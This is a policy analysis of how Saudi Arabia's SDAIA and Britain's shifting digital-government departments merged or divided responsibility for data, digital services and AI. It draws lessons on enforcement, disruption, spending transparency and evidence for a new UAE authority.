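The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) contains the National Data Management Office, which trains organisations to follow the country's data protection law. SDAIA also built the National Data Bank and an analytics platform called Estishraf. Most government organisations had limited access to other bodies' data and struggled to find what they needed, according to ITU's *The National Data Bank (NDB) and Estishraf*, an entry in a 2024 prize contest.

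In Saudi Arabia, a separate Digital Government Authority handles digital government. The website of GASTAT, the Saudi statistics agency, displays its registration number with that authority. A Saudi ministry that wants to put an AI service online may therefore still have to deal with two bodies. The UAE's merger is broader than Saudi Arabia's, so Saudi results cannot show what adding digital government would achieve.

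#### Connecting data without moving it

SDAIA lets more than 60 government entities integrate their data while keeping it in their own systems, according to GDN Online's account of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Under such an arrangement, a housing ministry could query another department's system to check whether an applicant earns less than a set amount, and receive only the answer. The department would keep and correct the record, and the ministry would not hold a copy that could go out of date.

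The UAE built something similar, the Government Service Bus, before its merger. Both cases suggest that a shared exchange, with rules for using it, matters more than giving all the data one owner.

More than 338 Saudi government entities have also published over 18,679 open datasets, according to Okaz. Outsiders can check these datasets by downloading them. The exchange of data between government systems is harder for them to assess, because a count of connected entities does not show how often a request fails or returns an old record.

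Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Wins UN Public Service Award 2026 for National Data Bank* (2026) reports that SDAIA's two platforms won a United Nations award that attracted more than 700 initiatives from 62 countries. The award is outside recognition, but it does not show what the platforms cost or whether a separate data office could have built them just as well.

#### Forty-eight decisions

Saudi Arabia is well ahead of the UAE in enforcing data protection. Its law has been fully enforceable since 14 September 2024, and businesses in several sectors have faced formal notifications, investigations and indictments, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). Specialised committees at SDAIA issued 48 decisions in 2025 confirming violations and imposing penalties. The violations included unlawfully collecting, processing or disclosing personal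 data, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*.

In *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement* (Alsubaie), the head of a privacy consultancy calls 2025 a turning point. A later round of penalties covered organisations that had not appointed a legally required data protection officer. Okaz reported "a number of decisions" in that round, which is too vague to show whether enforcement was increasing.

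These cases came long after the government created SDAIA. The law became fully enforceable about five years after SDAIA's founding. On the same timeline, the UAE would reach that point in 2031, although it already has a data protection law and could move faster if it issued the missing regulations. By 2025, Saudi Arabia had an enforceable law with committees to hear cases, which the UAE still lacks. A government could set these up in a merged body or a separate one.

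SDAIA also explains the law to other parts of government. In the second half of 2025 it held eight workshops for 1,240 representatives of 267 government entities, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Continues National Awareness Efforts on Personal Data Protection Law*. It held another three for the private sector and one for non-profit organisations. The UAE's data protection law exempts government bodies, so the Authority would need wider powers to enforce similar duties against a ministry.

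But SDAIA runs major data platforms and also houses the committees that punish misuse of data, a conflict much like the one the UAE's Authority would face. The total of 48 decisions does not show whether any concerned a government body, let alone one of SDAIA's own platforms. SDAIA could easily show that it enforces the law inside government too by publishing the number of cases against public bodies.

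### Britain's digital centre

Britain's merger was closer to the UAE's because it covered digital services, data and AI. The government had found in its *State of digital government review* that successful digital projects often happened "despite the system rather than because of it". It wanted one "digital centre of government" to fix this, but has kept changing which department does what.

| Date | Change |
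|---|---|
| February 2023 | The government creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| July 2024 | The Government Digital Service (GDS), the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI move to DSIT |
| January 2025 | DSIT combines these teams, the Geospatial Commission and part of a responsible technology unit |
| October 2025 | The Cabinet Office takes over policy for a planned digital identity scheme, while DSIT keeps the job of building it |
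| July 2026 | The government breaks up DSIT, sending GDS to the culture department and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office |

The NAO's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) gives the dates of the early moves, and a statement by Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, lists the teams. The government announced the later changes in *Machinery of government* and *Machinery of Government changes*.

#### What the merger achieved

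In March 2026 the digital government minister listed the launch of the GOV.UK app and a digital card for armed forces veterans among the developments since January 2025 (Murray (2026), in *Electronic Government*). People can use these services, but the list does not show that the teams had to merge to build them.

The merger may have helped more with skills. In Civil Service World's *Not just a policy department*, DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, said digital expertise among its senior leaders had grown "very, very significantly" in a year. As head of the department, Mian had a reason to defend the change, but moving digital specialists into a department could plausibly help bring them into senior posts.

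The Institute for Government was less impressed by the centre's work on AI, finding in January 2026 that GDS seemed to be struggling to lead across government and was missing chances to share lessons. GDS had not published information on all the AI tools it had tried. The institute's best example of a successful AI rollout was Assist, a tool for drafting communications introduced by the Government Communication Service, which is outside the merged centre. The service trained new users, published two reports on what it had learned, and reported that 70% of eligible staff had adopted the tool by May 2025.

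The UAE's HR agent is a similar example, as it also came from a body outside the merger. A central body should help other entities copy tools that work, including those it did not build.

#### Delays and costs

In May 2026 DSIT told a parliamentary committee that it would miss several deadlines for improving government AI. It moved the deadline for improving how government buys AI from January to September, and the deadline for measuring the cost of outdated computer systems from January to autumn. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) lists limited resources and restructuring among the reasons. Some of that restructuring involved government purchasing bodies, so the digital merger does not fully explain the delays.

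Another committee was more direct in June, finding that delays caused by the July 2024 move, "combined with shifting priorities", had "hamstrung" delivery of the government's digital plans, according to *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026). Its members thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre, but that moving it again so soon would be unrealistic. Seven weeks later the government announced that it would move GDS to the culture department.

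The merger had also left most digital spending with individual departments. Britain's public sector spends £26 billion a year on digital technology, and the committee found this money scattered across departments with too little transparency, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). GDS could not give ministers a full account of spending it did not control. The committee wanted GDS to make every department disclose its digital spending each year. It also recommended an urgent review of GDS's remit and a chief digital officer at the highest civil service rank, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. A minister told MPs that the government had no plans for such an officer, according to Civil Service World's *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role*.

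No total cost for the merger itself has been published. Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that restructuring departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity, new IT and aligning salaries are included. That figure is for restructuring in general, but it shows why moving a few teams can be expensive even when nobody builds anything new.

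#### Separating AI from digital government again

On 22 July 2026, five weeks after the UAE announced its merger, Britain announced that it would divide responsibility for AI and digital government between two departments. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector, with a new taskforce close to the prime minister. The Government Digital Service (GDS) moved to the culture department, DCMS, but kept the Incubator for AI. A September staff chart also places the Government Chief AI Officer in GDS (DCMS, 2026). A ministry looking for help with AI could therefore reasonably approach either department.

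The break-up does not prove that the merger had failed. A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was reorganising much of the government, and the teams merged into GDS mostly moved together. In explaining the break-up, the government said that technology should support every part of the economy and did not criticise GDS's performance. Dunlop argues that Burnham should have given DSIT more backing instead of dismantling it just after the hardest part of the reorganisation was over.

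Dunlop also notes that GDS had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. This weakens the committee's case that the Cabinet Office was the right home for it, and suggests that being close to the prime minister is not enough. Markson reports in *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* that GDS still had two interim leaders in August.

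Divided responsibility hurt Britain's digital identity plans, though other problems contributed. Responsibility for the policy moved to the Cabinet Office while the teams building the system stayed in DSIT, an arrangement the Institute for Government found hard to justify. In July 2026 responsibility for the policy moved again, and the government dropped its proposals the same month, according to the NAO's *Managing digital identity*. The NAO also found no single model for success in other countries.

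### What applies to the UAE

The British lesson most relevant to the UAE is that a reorganisation can disrupt work for a long time. Almost two years after GDS moved to DSIT, MPs were still blaming the move for delays. If disruption in the UAE lasted as long from June 2026, it would continue past the April 2028 deadline for agentic AI. The Authority could avoid some of it by appointing a director general early and leaving working systems such as UAE Pass with their current teams until the legal transfer is ready.

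Britain also shows why the Authority will need powers over bodies it has not absorbed. Unless its founding law lets it require every federal entity to report its AI spending, failures and data problems, it could merge three offices and still know little about the other ministries' systems or where fragmentation remains.

The UAE's small size should make its merger easier. Britain's public sector spends more on digital technology each year than the UAE's federal government expects to raise in revenue. It also has nearly 100,000 digital staff, about twice the number of federal employees that the UAE's HR agent serves. The UAE has fewer people to move and probably fewer old systems to replace, so Britain's costs would be a poor estimate of the UAE's.

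The UAE's leadership is also more stable than Britain's. One British prime minister created DSIT in 2023, and another abolished it in 2026. Al Olama has been the UAE's AI minister since 2017, and no election is likely to change the prime minister halfway through the merger. The Authority should therefore have longer to recover from a difficult start, but a poor arrangement could also last longer.

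SDAIA connects bodies under one national government, while the UAE's Authority has to negotiate with the emirates. The Saudi system's 60 connected entities are therefore weak evidence of whether Sharjah would open its land register to a federal tax agent.

A lack of reported delays in the UAE is weak evidence that its merger is going better than Britain's, because Britain's problems are easier to find. British MPs question officials, auditors publish reports and departments release evaluations that can be unflattering. The business department, for instance, found no robust evidence that time saved by an AI assistant had improved productivity, according to the Institute for Government. The UAE has a national audit body, the UAE Accountability Authority, but it is unclear whether it has published comparable reviews of digital government.

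The UAE could still produce better evidence than either country. Because much of the merger seems not to have happened yet, officials could record how long approvals, data requests and corrections take now, then publish the same figures each year. They would need to include work that involves bodies outside the merger, such as the identity authority, so that the Authority did not get credit for a general improvement.
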